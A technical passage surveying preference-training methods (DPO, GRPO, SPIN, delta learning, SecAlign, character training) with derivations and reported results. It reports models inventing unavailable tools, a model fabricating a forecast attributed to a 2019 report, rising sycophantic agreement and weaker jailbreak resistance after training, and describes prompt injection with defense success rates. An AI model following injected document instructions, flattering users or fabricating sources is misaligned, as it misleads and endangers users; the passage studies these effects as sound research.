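| Reinforcement learning without reasoning | 41.4% | 63.6% | 0.28 |
| Reinforcement learning with reasoning | 90.2% | 100.0% | 0.45 |
| The same, plus a warning in the prompt | 87.5% | 98.9% | 0.44 |
| The same, plus DPO | 55.8% | 71.4% | 0.34 |

DPO worked much better than the warning. It reversed about 62% of the increase in hallucination when no tool was available, but also removed about 48% of the gain in reward. The final model still hallucinated more than the original in both settings.

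Yin and colleagues call this loss of usefulness unavoidable, but their evidence is weak because it comes from one DPO setup on one model. A different mix of the two kinds of pairs, or a likelihood term on correct tool calls, might preserve more usefulness. The result resembles the spread of refusals in unlearning, where pairs that ranked a proper answer above a refusal also didn't fully prevent the problem.

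### How GRPO works

Reinforcement learning can use the same automatic checks without a fixed set of pairs. The model writes several responses, a program gives each one a reward, and training makes the better ones more likely. An older algorithm, proximal policy optimization (PPO), trains a second network to predict the reward and reinforces responses whose reward is higher than predicted. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which DeepSeek used to train DeepSeek-R1, replaces that network with a comparison between responses to the same prompt.

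For each prompt, the current model samples a group of G responses. If response i gets reward rᵢ, its advantage is

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − average reward in the group) / (standard deviation of the rewards in the group)

Training then moves the parameters in the direction

average over the group of Aᵢ · ∇ log π(yᵢ|x)

Training raises the probability of responses with a positive advantage and lowers it for those with a negative one. The original form of GRPO divides each response's contribution by its length. GRPO also limits, or clips, how far each token's probability can move before the model generates new samples, and it often includes a KL penalty.

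Take a group of two, with a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. If one response is right, the average is 0.5 and the standard deviation is also 0.5. The advantages are (1 − 0.5)/0.5 = 1 and (0 − 0.5)/0.5 = −1, so the update is

½ · [∇ log π(right) − ∇ log π(wrong)]

leaving aside lengths and clipping. The bracket is the same as in DPO's gradient, with the right answer as the chosen response and the wrong one as the rejected response. If both answers are right or both are wrong, the rewards equal their average, and the update is zero.

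Larger groups give a similar formula. Let p be the share of right answers in the group. Each right answer has an advantage of √((1 − p)/p), each wrong one has −√(p/(1 − p)), and the update becomes

√(p(1 − p)) · [average ∇ log π over right answers − average ∇ log π over wrong answers]

With 4 right answers out of 16, the advantages are 1.73 and −0.58, and the factor in front is 0.43. The factor is largest, at 0.5, when half the answers are right. The difference between the two averages equals the average difference over all 48 pairs of a right and a wrong answer. *When Right Meets Wrong* (2026) derives the same result and describes GRPO as an implicit comparison of all these pairs. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* uses the factor to relate two variants. Dr. GRPO omits the division by the standard deviation, and DAPO discards groups whose answers all get the same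 reward.

### Two samples or sixteen

Wu, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *It Takes Two*, argue that the contrast between right and wrong answers matters more to GRPO than an accurate estimate of the average reward, which requires a large group. If the estimate mattered most, groups of two should work badly. They define a contrastive loss as one whose gradient raises the probability of positive examples and lowers that of negative ones, with coefficients that depend on the loss. They prove that maximizing GRPO's objective is equivalent to minimizing an estimate of such a loss. DPO also fits the definition, with one positive and one negative example.

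Contrasting right and wrong answers can also reduce gradient noise. Suppose the gradients from the two answers vary equally from sample to sample, with correlation ρ. The variance of their difference is then 2(1 − ρ) times that of either gradient. At ρ = 0.8, subtracting the wrong answer's gradient cuts the variance by 60%, but below ρ = 0.5 it increases the variance. The gradients are likely to correlate because the same model wrote both answers to the same question. This correlation also makes likelihood displacement possible.

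To test the idea, Wu and colleagues trained three small models on mathematics problems, using groups of 2 and groups of 16. They tested them on five benchmarks, with 32 attempts per question. The results are simple averages of accuracy across the benchmarks.

| Model | Training problems | Before | 2 samples | 16 samples | Hours, 2 samples | Hours, 16 samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, 1.5B | MATH | 18.1% | 33.4% | 34.3% | 2.1 | 8.5 |
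| Qwen, 7B | MATH | 21.3% | 40.4% | 39.9% | 2.4 | 9.3 |
| DeepSeek, 1.5B | MATH | 33.3% | 42.2% | 43.8% | 7.1 | 38.4 |
| Qwen, 1.5B | DAPO-Math | 18.1% | 33.9% | 35.9% | 2.1 | 13.3 |
| Qwen, 7B | DAPO-Math | 21.3% | 41.7% | 42.9% | 3.6 | 17.7 |

Wu and colleagues report that groups of two kept 98.1% of the performance with 12.5% of the samples and 21% of the training time. The 98.1% includes what the models could already do before training. Groups of two kept about 94% of the average improvement in the table, which is still a good result for an eighth of the samples.

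The largest loss was on AIME 2025, where the DeepSeek model's chance of getting at least one of 32 attempts right fell from 56.4% with groups of 16 to 46.8% with groups of two. The 7-billion-parameter Qwen model trained on MATH gained 4.6 points on the same measure, so some of the drop is probably noise from a test with 30 problems.

Small groups can also make training less stable. *Comparative Analysis and Parametric Tuning of PPO, GRPO, and DAPO* (2025) reports that training a 1.5-billion-parameter model fluctuated more with groups of two than with groups of four or eight. Wu and colleagues address this by including more prompts in each batch, since the noise depends on the total number of samples in the batch.

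Hard questions are a more serious problem. If the model solves a question 5% of the time, both samples in a group of two are wrong 90% of the time, and the model learns nothing from them. Even in a group of eight, all the samples are wrong 66% of the time. *Bayes-Adaptive MDPs for Rollout Allocation to Enhance GRPO Training* (2026) therefore proposes varying the number of samples, since easy questions get more than they need. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) recommends groups of two mainly for questions that the model solves 30% to 70% of the time.

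Wu and colleagues reply that eight visits to a question with two samples each are at least as likely to produce a right answer as one visit with 16, provided the model doesn't get worse between visits. This holds when the total number of samples is equal, but in their main experiments groups of two had only an eighth as many samples as groups of 16, so the argument doesn't cover the comparison in the table.

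The group size also changes how much weight each question gets relative to the others. For a question that the model solves with probability p, the average update is proportional to p(1 − p) with groups of two and to about √(p(1 − p)) with very large groups. A question with p = 0.1 therefore gets 36% as much weight as one with p = 0.5 with groups of two, and 60% as much with very large groups. Wu and colleagues consider it an open question whether the extra weight on hard questions helps.

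### Is GRPO a form of DPO?

*It Takes Two* is subtitled "Your GRPO Is Secretly DPO". Gaikwad, who compared 33 methods, offers a proof that GRPO and DPO are different. The proof uses four responses to one prompt, with rewards of 1.0, 0.6, 0.3 and −0.2.

If the group contains only a and b, the average reward is 0.8 and the standard deviation is 0.2, so the advantages are 1 for a and −1 for b, a difference of 2. With all four responses in the group, the average is 0.425 and the standard deviation is about 0.438, so the advantages are 1.31 for a and 0.40 for b, a difference of 0.91. (Gaikwad rounds the standard deviation to 0.45 and gets 0.89.) The comparison between a and b depends only on those two responses and the prompt in DPO, but in GRPO it also depends on the other responses in the group.

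In the example, enlarging the group changes the direction of the update to b as well as its size. Training makes b less likely in the smaller group but more likely in the larger one, because b is better than c and d.

*Agentic Multi-Turn Reasoning* (September 2026) seems to reach the opposite conclusion. It proves that GRPO and DPO combine the same pairwise directions, each of the form ∇ log π(right) − ∇ log π(wrong), and differ only in the positive weights they give them. The proof assumes rewards of 0 or 1, no clipping, and updates that treat each response as a whole.

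The two results are compatible, and a little algebra shows why. For any rewards, GRPO's update without clipping or division by length equals

1/(G² · standard deviation) · Σ over pairs of (rᵢ − rⱼ) · [∇ log π(yᵢ) − ∇ log π(yⱼ)]

Every pair pushes toward the response with the higher reward. In Gaikwad's example, the comparison between a and b favors a in both groups. Its weight is 0.4/(4 × 0.2) = 0.5 in the group of two and 0.4/(16 × 0.438), or about 0.06, in the group of four. In the larger group, the comparisons of b with c and d push b up, and together they outweigh its comparison with a. The direction for each pair agrees with DPO's, but the weight depends on the group, which Gaikwad proves is impossible for DPO.

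The difference remains when rewards are 0 or 1. A right answer's advantage exceeds a wrong answer's by 2 in a group with one of each, and by 2.31 in a group with one right answer and three wrong ones.

Two methods can push the model in the same direction on every pair and still move it in opposite directions overall, because they weight the pairs differently. Suppose one pair would raise a parameter by 1 and another would lower it by 1. A method that gives them weights of 0.3 and 0.1 raises the parameter by 0.2, while a method that gives them weights of 0.1 and 0.3 lowers it by 0.2.

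| | DPO | GRPO with rewards of 0 and 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Weight | β · σ(−βΔ) for each pair | √(p(1 − p)), shared among all right-wrong pairs in the group |
| When the weight fades | The model has separated the pair | The group is almost all right or almost all wrong |
| Role of the reference model | Part of the score | Optional KL penalty |
| Source of responses | Usually fixed before training | The current model |

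DPO's weight on a pair depends on how strongly the model already prefers one response to the other, while GRPO's depends on how often the model succeeds on the prompt. With groups of two, GRPO gives the same initial weight to every pair that has one correct and one incorrect response. Its updates correspond to a plain difference between the two responses' log-probabilities, and it limits each round of training by clipping instead of using DPO's logistic curve.

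Gaikwad's classification also leaves out the source of the responses. Several online methods, which generate new pairs during training, fall into the same class as DPO because they use an equivalent objective. Gaikwad notes that equivalent objectives can still lead to different trained models. For a developer, the choice between old and new samples may matter more than the mathematical form of the objective.

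### What fresh samples add

In a fixed set of pairs, the rejected responses contain mistakes that some model made before training began. The current model may stop making those mistakes during training, and lowering the probability of the rejected responses further can concentrate probability on a few tokens. Fresh samples contain the mistakes the model makes now. There is similar evidence from the unlearning method CiPO, where the model forgot substantially more when the developers replaced the rejected responses in each round.

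Fresh samples also give GRPO a stopping point, which DPO lacks. When a model answers a question correctly every time, all the rewards in the group are equal and GRPO makes no further update on that question. If an update makes right answers less likely, the next group will contain more wrong answers, and later updates can correct this. DPO's loss, however, still decreases when the preferred response becomes less likely, as long as the rejected response's probability falls by a larger factor.

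The factuality experiments give a rough estimate of how much this helps. Besides using DPO, Chen and colleagues trained the fine-tuned Llama model with GRPO, using four newly generated answers per question and several rewards. The relevance reward goes to answers that a language model prefers to the original model's answers.

| Training | Precision | Supported claims | Win rate against original |
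|---|---|---|---|
| DPO, pairs ranked by precision | 67.8% | 25.7 | 37.8% |
| GRPO, precision | 69.7% | 30.0 | 43.5% |
| GRPO, precision and detail | 74.5% | 38.3 | 36.9% |
| GRPO, precision and relevance | 68.1% | 29.0 | 54.4% |

The last version has a win rate 16.6 points higher than DPO's. But GRPO with precision alone, which uses the same criterion as the DPO pairs, is only 5.7 points ahead. The other 10.9 points came from adding relevance to the reward. Even the 5.7 points may not all come from fresh samples, because GRPO also used every answer in each group and had no rule for matching lengths. A fairer test would train DPO on pairs ranked by both precision and relevance.

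The third row also shows that fresh samples don't protect against a bad measure. Rewarding detail gave the best precision and the most supported claims, but a lower win rate than DPO, because the model added true statements that had little to do with the question.

Fixed pairs have advantages too. The developer can run a slow checker once, before training starts. VeriScore originally took about two minutes per answer, and Chen and colleagues had to cut this to under five seconds to use it during GRPO. Fixed pairs can also include solutions that the model can't yet find. When every answer in a group fails, GRPO has nothing to reinforce, but Cai and colleagues could still pair a failed answer with DeepSeek-R1's solution.

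*Group-Relative REINFORCE Is Secretly an Off-Policy Algorithm* derives a close variant of GRPO without assuming that the current model generated the responses. This gives some theoretical support for reusing older samples, which can save a good deal of computing time.

Developers can therefore combine features of the two methods. GRPO with groups of two is already close to DPO on fresh pairs. Wu and colleagues also drew new samples to replace groups whose responses all earned the same reward. In a longer run on MATH, this version scored higher than groups of 16 and took less time. *Not All Rollouts are Useful* (2025) generates many responses per prompt but trains on only the most informative ones, because generating text is easier to parallelize than updating the model.

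The methods can also be used one after the other, as Yin and colleagues did. They first trained their model with GRPO, which made it invent tools, and then used DPO to teach it to admit when a tool was missing. A natural alternative would be to add requests with missing tools to the GRPO stage and reward the model for admitting the problem. The model could then practice both behaviors at once, and the reward would directly set the balance between using tools and declining to.

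## Pairs ranked by where the text came from

InfiAlign used a program to check every solution, but all the chosen solutions also came from stronger models. Other methods skip the check and rank the two responses in each pair only by where they came from. The chosen response may come from a written demonstration, a larger model, or a model told to play a character, and no one judges whether it is better than the rejected one. Developers can make such pairs cheaply and in large numbers, but training can amplify any difference between the two sources, including ones the developer never intended.

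### What the loss learns from two sources

Suppose every chosen response is a random sample from source P, and every rejected response is a random sample from source R. For two texts a and b, the dataset ranks a above b in proportion to P(a)·R(b), and b above a in proportion to P(b)·R(a). The pairwise logistic loss is lowest when the scaled margin equals the log of the odds between these two cases. With DPO's log-ratio as the score, this gives

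π_opt(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · [P(y|x) / R(y|x)]^(1/β) / constant

where the constant depends only on the prompt. Chen, Deng and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Play Fine-Tuning Converts Weak Language Models to Strong Language Models*, proved this for the case where R is the reference model itself.

The formula shows how two sources can improve a model that is more accurate than either. Suppose a question has one right and one wrong answer, and the model in training is right 70% of the time, source P 50% and source R 30%. The odds of a right answer are 2.33 under the model, 1 under P and 0.43 under R. At β = 1, the optimum multiplies the model's odds by the ratio of P's odds to R's, which is also 2.33. The resulting odds are 5.44, or 84% right answers. Fine-tuning on P's answers alone would lower the model's accuracy towards 50%.

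The same arithmetic applies to any other difference between P and R. If P opens 50% of its answers with "Certainly" and R opens 30% that way, a model that already does so 70% of the time would also move to 84%.

### Self-play against written demonstrations

SPIN (self-play fine-tuning), the method that Chen, Deng and colleagues introduced, needs only an ordinary fine-tuning dataset of prompts and demonstrations. It repeats three steps:

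1. The current model answers the prompts.
2. DPO trains a new model with the demonstration as the chosen response, the current model's answer as the rejected one, and the current model as the reference.
3. The new model becomes the current model.

If the model's answers have the same distribution as the demonstrations, P/R is 1 for every text and the optimum is the current model. For any two texts, each is then equally often the preferred one. A scaled margin of 1 between them gives a loss of 0.313 in one order and 1.313 in the other, for an average of 0.813, which is higher than the loss of 0.693 at a margin of zero. The current model is optimal only on average over the two sources. A real dataset usually has one demonstration per prompt, so a model can still lower the loss by memorizing which text was the demonstration.

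A single round can also overshoot. By the formula, if training reached the exact optimum, each round would multiply the log-odds gap between the model and the demonstrations by 1 − 1/β. This factor is 0 at β = 1 and 0.8 at β = 5, but it is −9 at β = 0.1, which means the model would overshoot by nine times the original gap. SPIN used β = 0.1 in its first three rounds, so its success there depended on stopping well short of the optimum. It used β = 5 in the last round.

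Chen, Deng and colleagues started from a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model already fine-tuned on UltraChat, a set of chatbot dialogues, then trained it with SPIN on 50,000 of the same prompts. The average in the table covers six benchmarks, including the three shown.

| Training | Average | TruthfulQA | GSM8K | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 58.14 | 43.73 | 26.76 | 60.92 |
| One more pass of fine-tuning | 57.23 | 44.39 | 25.85 | 57.89 |
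| SPIN, round 1 | 60.80 | 49.18 | 35.10 | 60.03 |
| SPIN, round 2 | 62.12 | 55.17 | 35.78 | 59.34 |
| SPIN, round 3 | 62.97 | 54.91 | 38.06 | 59.93 |
| SPIN, round 4 | 63.16 | 54.90 | 38.97 | 59.99 |

The same starting model scored 61.31 after DPO on 62,000 pairs ranked by GPT-4, so SPIN passed that score in its second round without any new rankings. SPIN's gains shrank from 2.66 points in the first round to 0.19 in the fourth, as the theory predicts. But the last two rounds used a fifth of the earlier learning rate, which would have slowed progress regardless of the theory.

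Chen, Deng and colleagues describe the demonstrations as human, but OpenAI's models wrote the UltraChat dialogues. SPIN was therefore training its model to imitate another chatbot, whose stock phrases are an obvious cue to where a text came from. One prompt asks how the economic growth of Horsham, an English town, compares with that of its neighbors. The demonstration says it has no access to the latest data and recommends official statistics. After three rounds, the model had learned to open with a similar disclaimer but not to be cautious, and it went on to give a growth forecast of 2.3% a year, which it attributed to a 2019 report.

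In imitation, length and style are part of the target, so learning them isn't a mistake in itself. The paper's ablations vary the amount of data and the number of passes but don't control for length or style, so they don't show whether the benchmark gains came from anything more.

Later papers report a different problem as the two sources converge. When the model's answer is identical to the demonstration, the margin is zero for every possible model. *Triplets Better Than Pairs* (2026) points out that any model is then optimal, and attributes unstable training to this. A constant loss has no gradient, so these pairs don't change the model, but they also don't counteract changes caused by noise in the other pairs. *SPACE* (2025) avoids the problem by scoring demonstrations and generated answers separately instead of training on the gap between them.

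### A weak answer over a weaker one

SPIN needs demonstrations that are better than the model's own answers. In *The Delta Learning Hypothesis*, Geng, Ivison and colleagues (2025) propose that a pair can help even when neither answer is better than what the model already writes, as long as one is better than the other. They call this difference in quality the delta.

Their simplest experiment counted bold headings. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct used 5.9 per answer on average, and the training answers had only two or three.

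| Training | Bold headings per answer |
|---|---|
| None | 5.9 |
| Fine-tuning on answers with 3 | 4.4 |
| DPO, 3 headings chosen over 2 | 81.1 |
| DPO, 2 headings chosen over 3 | 1.1 |
| DPO, 3 headings chosen over 3 | 6.1 |

Fine-tuning moved the model towards writing three headings. DPO moved it in the direction from two headings to three and continued past three until the model turned almost every word into a heading, because the pairs gave a direction without specifying where to stop.

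For the main experiment, they trained Tülu-3-8B-SFT, an openly developed 8-billion-parameter model that had not yet had preference training. A small model wrote each chosen response, and the next smaller model in the same family wrote the rejected one. The original Tülu 3 recipe used much larger models to write the responses and GPT-4o to rank them, and the ranking alone cost about $10,000. The scores are averages over 11 benchmarks.

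| Pairs | Chosen source's own score | Rejected source's own score | Trained model's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 57.2 |
| Qwen 2.5, 3B over 1.5B | 57.5 | 45.8 | 63.4 |
| Llama 3.2, 3B over 1B | 55.5 | 38.7 | 61.1 |
| Qwen 2.5, 1.5B over 0.5B | 45.8 | 34.3 | 59.3 |
| Original Tülu 3 pairs | – | – | 63.0 |

Some of the gain in the best result could come from imitating a model that is better at math, rather than from learning from weak answers. The larger Qwen model's average matches the trained model's, but it scores 63.1 on the MATH benchmark, where the trained model started at 31.2. The third set of pairs gives cleaner evidence of learning from weak answers. Its sources scored 66.2 and 39.2 on GSM8K, and training on their answers raised the model's score from 76.0 to 79.8. In a separate comparison, ordinary fine-tuning on Qwen's answers helped only when the Qwen model was stronger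 than the model in training.

A control experiment used Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's own answers as the chosen responses, so they could not be better than what the model already wrote. The rejected responses came from a 3-billion-parameter model from the same family. DPO on these pairs raised the 8B model's average over eight benchmarks from 63.9 to 64.3, whereas fine-tuning on its own answers lowered it to 62.7 and DPO with the pairs reversed lowered it to 63.2. So it matters which response in each pair is chosen, though the gain is small. But reversing the pairs also reverses every difference in length and style, so the control can't show that the difference in quality was what mattered.

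Geng and colleagues measured obvious cues such as length. In the best dataset, the chosen responses averaged 709 tokens and the rejected ones 777. For the two smallest Qwen models, the averages were 777 and 1,318. They suspect that the weaker models sometimes repeat themselves until they reach the length limit. If so, training may partly teach a model not to ramble. Their ablations changed the labels, the starting model and the loss, but not the lengths. SimPO, which divides by length, still raised the average score to 62.4. This suggests that total length doesn't explain the whole gain, but other signs of a small model might still contribute.

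In safety tests, ranking pairs by model size did harm. After training on the best dataset, the model's score for resisting attempts to bypass its safeguards fell from 90.1 to 74.7, compared with 79.1 after training on the original Tülu 3 pairs. The larger Qwen model, whose responses were ranked first, was itself easier to manipulate than the smaller one, scoring 57.6 against 71.1.

### Why the difference can point the right way

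Geng and colleagues also prove a result for a much simpler case, where the trained model (the student) and the two sources (the teachers) are linear classifiers with two possible labels. Each classifier is a vector, and its accuracy depends only on the angle between its vector and the correct one. On average, training moves the student along the chosen teacher's vector minus the rejected teacher's, with both scaled to length one. The component of this difference in the correct direction is

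cosine of the chosen teacher's angle − cosine of the rejected teacher's angle

which is positive whenever the chosen teacher is more accurate. The rest of the difference is noise from the teachers' errors. In a space with many dimensions, that noise is usually almost perpendicular to the student's own errors, so it rarely makes them worse at first. For a student with 80% accuracy and teachers with 70% and 60%, at least nine in ten teacher pairs help once there are more than 2,000 dimensions.

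The improvement can be small, though. The three cosines in this example are 0.81, 0.59 and 0.31. If the classifiers' errors are unrelated, the student's accuracy rises only from 80% to about 80.2% even when training stops at the best moment, and with further training the noise dominates. Two language models from the same family probably share many errors, which the subtraction would remove, so real pairs may work better. The theorem explains why the direction can be right, but not the six-point gain in the main experiment.

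Some differences in quality also do not help. Among 21 datasets built from pairs of Qwen models, performance rose with the gap in GPT-4o's ratings up to about 0.55 on a five-point scale, then levelled off. Training on pairs that favoured the 72-billion-parameter model's answers over those of the 32- or 14-billion-parameter model made the trained model worse, and both responses became less likely during training. Geng and colleagues suspect that this drop, called likelihood displacement, is especially harmful when even the rejected answers are much better than the model's own.

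*Decomposing the Delta* (2026) tested what the difference between paired answers consists of in mathematics. It compared all four combinations of right and wrong answers, with one model writing both answers in every pair. The best and worst combinations were only 1.1 points apart, and even training on pairs of two wrong answers improved the starting model, so correctness was evidently only part of what the model learned.

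*Olmo 3* (2025), the report on a family of open models, describes using this method to pair answers that no longer helped as fine-tuning data with even worse ones. For the 7-billion-parameter model, the preference data included 125,000 pairs in which Qwen3-32B wrote the chosen response and Qwen3-0.6B the rejected one. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) found that the model's rate of sycophantic agreement, or agreeing with users to please them, more than doubled after DPO. Training on the size-ranked pairs alone produced a higher rate than training on GPT-judged pairs alone. This can happen even when the prompts don't invite flattery, so a developer who inspects only the prompts could miss the problem.

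### The user's request over an injected one

Assistants that read documents are vulnerable to prompt injection, where a document contains an instruction and the model follows it instead of the user's. For example, if a user asks for a summary of a web page about Lena Hartmann and the page contains a request for a poem about trains, a secure model writes the summary.

Chen, Chaudhuri and colleagues (2024), in *SecAlign*, turned this rule into training pairs. They took an example from an ordinary instruction dataset and inserted a second example's instruction into the first one's document. The answer to the first instruction is the chosen response, and the answer to the second is the rejected one. A program can assemble the pairs without anyone writing or judging new text.

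This construction removes most stylistic cues, since both answers come from the same dataset and an answer rejected in one pair can be chosen in another. The chosen and rejected answers still aren't perfectly matched, because any example can supply a rejected answer but only examples with a document can supply a chosen one.

An earlier defense, StruQ, fine-tuned models on the correct answer alone. In an experiment with Llama-7B, this left the average log-probability of the answer to the injected instruction at about −140. SecAlign lowered it to about −300 with little effect on the correct answer. Both methods were then tested against attacks that an automated search had optimized against the defended model. The table shows the success rate of the strongest attack on 208 requests.

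| Defense | Mistral-7B-Instruct | Llama-3-8B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|
| None | 89% | 97% |
| StruQ | 27% | 45% |
| SecAlign | 1% | 8% |

Simpler, handwritten attacks never succeeded against SecAlign, and models trained with it did as well as undefended ones on ordinary requests. Chen, Chaudhuri and colleagues later used an improved version to build a 70-billion-parameter open model, which they describe as more robust than existing commercial defenses.

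These success rates apply only to the attacks in the test. *May I have your Attention?* (2025) reports breaking defenses based on fine-tuning, and SecAlign is among those it examines. A low rate in one test therefore doesn't guarantee security, and developers still need to limit what an assistant can do after reading untrusted text.

The most likely unintended cue is position. In SecAlign's training data, the injected instruction always comes at the end of the document, so a model could learn to ignore whatever comes last. Chen, Chaudhuri and colleagues compared attacks at different positions, but this doesn't show how the model treats harmless text at the end. *Defenses Against Prompt Attacks Learn Surface Heuristics* (2026) found this fault in defenses trained by supervised fine-tuning. The models rejected harmless passages because they came late in the prompt, contained words common in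 attacks, or concerned unfamiliar topics. That finding doesn't show whether a pairwise loss reduces these errors. A pairwise loss also trains the model against the rejected answer, but the injected text is in the same place in every pair, so the model could still learn to rely on position.

### In character over out of character

Developers also use pairs to give a chatbot a stable personality. In *Open Character Training*, Maiya, Bartsch and colleagues (2025) wrote roughly ten first-person statements for each of 11 characters, including a humorous, a loving and a deliberately malicious character. GLM 4.5 Air, a larger model than the one being trained, received the statements and answered prompts in character to produce the chosen responses. The model being trained answered the same prompts without the statements to produce the rejected responses.

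They trained three models of 4 to 8 billion parameters with DPO at β = 0.1, plus a KL penalty and a small likelihood term on the chosen response. The training prompts left out the statements, so the model had to adopt the character by default. In a second stage, the trained model generated conversations with a copy of itself and reflections on its own character, and they used these texts for ordinary fine-tuning.

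One test measured whether the trained model still showed the character in a conversation that had started without it. The original model gave the first answer, the user asked for more, and the trained model continued. A classifier then tried to identify the character from the continuation. The table gives the classifier's F1 score, which is 1 for perfect identification.

| Training | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B | Gemma 3 4B |
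|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs only | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.84 |
| Pairs, then self-written texts | 0.95 | 0.86 | 0.95 |

Training on the pairs alone gave the model a recognizable character, but the second stage, training on self-written texts, made it much more consistent. With both stages, the character also held up better on average than with a system prompt or steering vectors when users told the model to stop role-playing.

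GLM wrote all of the chosen responses and none of the rejected ones, so their source is an obvious cue that training could pick up. The rejected responses come from the reference model, as in the first round of SPIN, so at β = 1 the optimum is GLM in character, including all its other habits. If GLM without the statements had written the rejected responses, the habits common to both versions would largely have cancelled out. Maiya and colleagues compared their method with prompting, steering and the first stage alone, but not with this alternative.

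GLM's style can't explain everything, since all 11 characters shared it and the classifier could still tell them apart. But the benchmark results suggest that the models learned something besides character. Qwen's score on WinoGrande, a test of common sense, rose from 59.5% to 70.2% with a character devoted to human flourishing, 70.0% with the loving one and 67.2% with the malicious one. Its TruthfulQA score fell by about seven points with both benevolent characters, although Maiya and colleagues report notable changes only for the malicious one. Such different characters are unlikely to have raised the WinoGrande score by similar amounts independently, so the rise probably came from something their training shared, such as GLM's style or the format of its answers.

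Before training begins, a simple classifier can show how easily the two sources can be told apart. *More is Less* (2025) used a linear classifier on two kinds of safety data. It clearly separated GPT-4o's answers from those of the model being trained, but was less accurate when that model had written both answers and a reward model had ranked them. The paper links the clear separation to worse safety training, and suggests that models learned superficial patterns instead of safety. The result would be harder to interpret for character training, because answers in character should be easy to recognize. A developer would need to remove the character, for example by having both models answer without the statements, and test whether the classifier could still identify the source.

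Training on an unrelated character is another useful control, because any effect both characters produce can't come from the intended traits. *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents* (2026) includes such a control in its tests of whether training can make models more cautious about risk. Character training can also be done without pairs. *It's Just a Small Weapon* (2026) combines synthetic documents, fine-tuning on answers written under the character's rules, and reinforcement learning with a judge that scores how well answers follow those rules.
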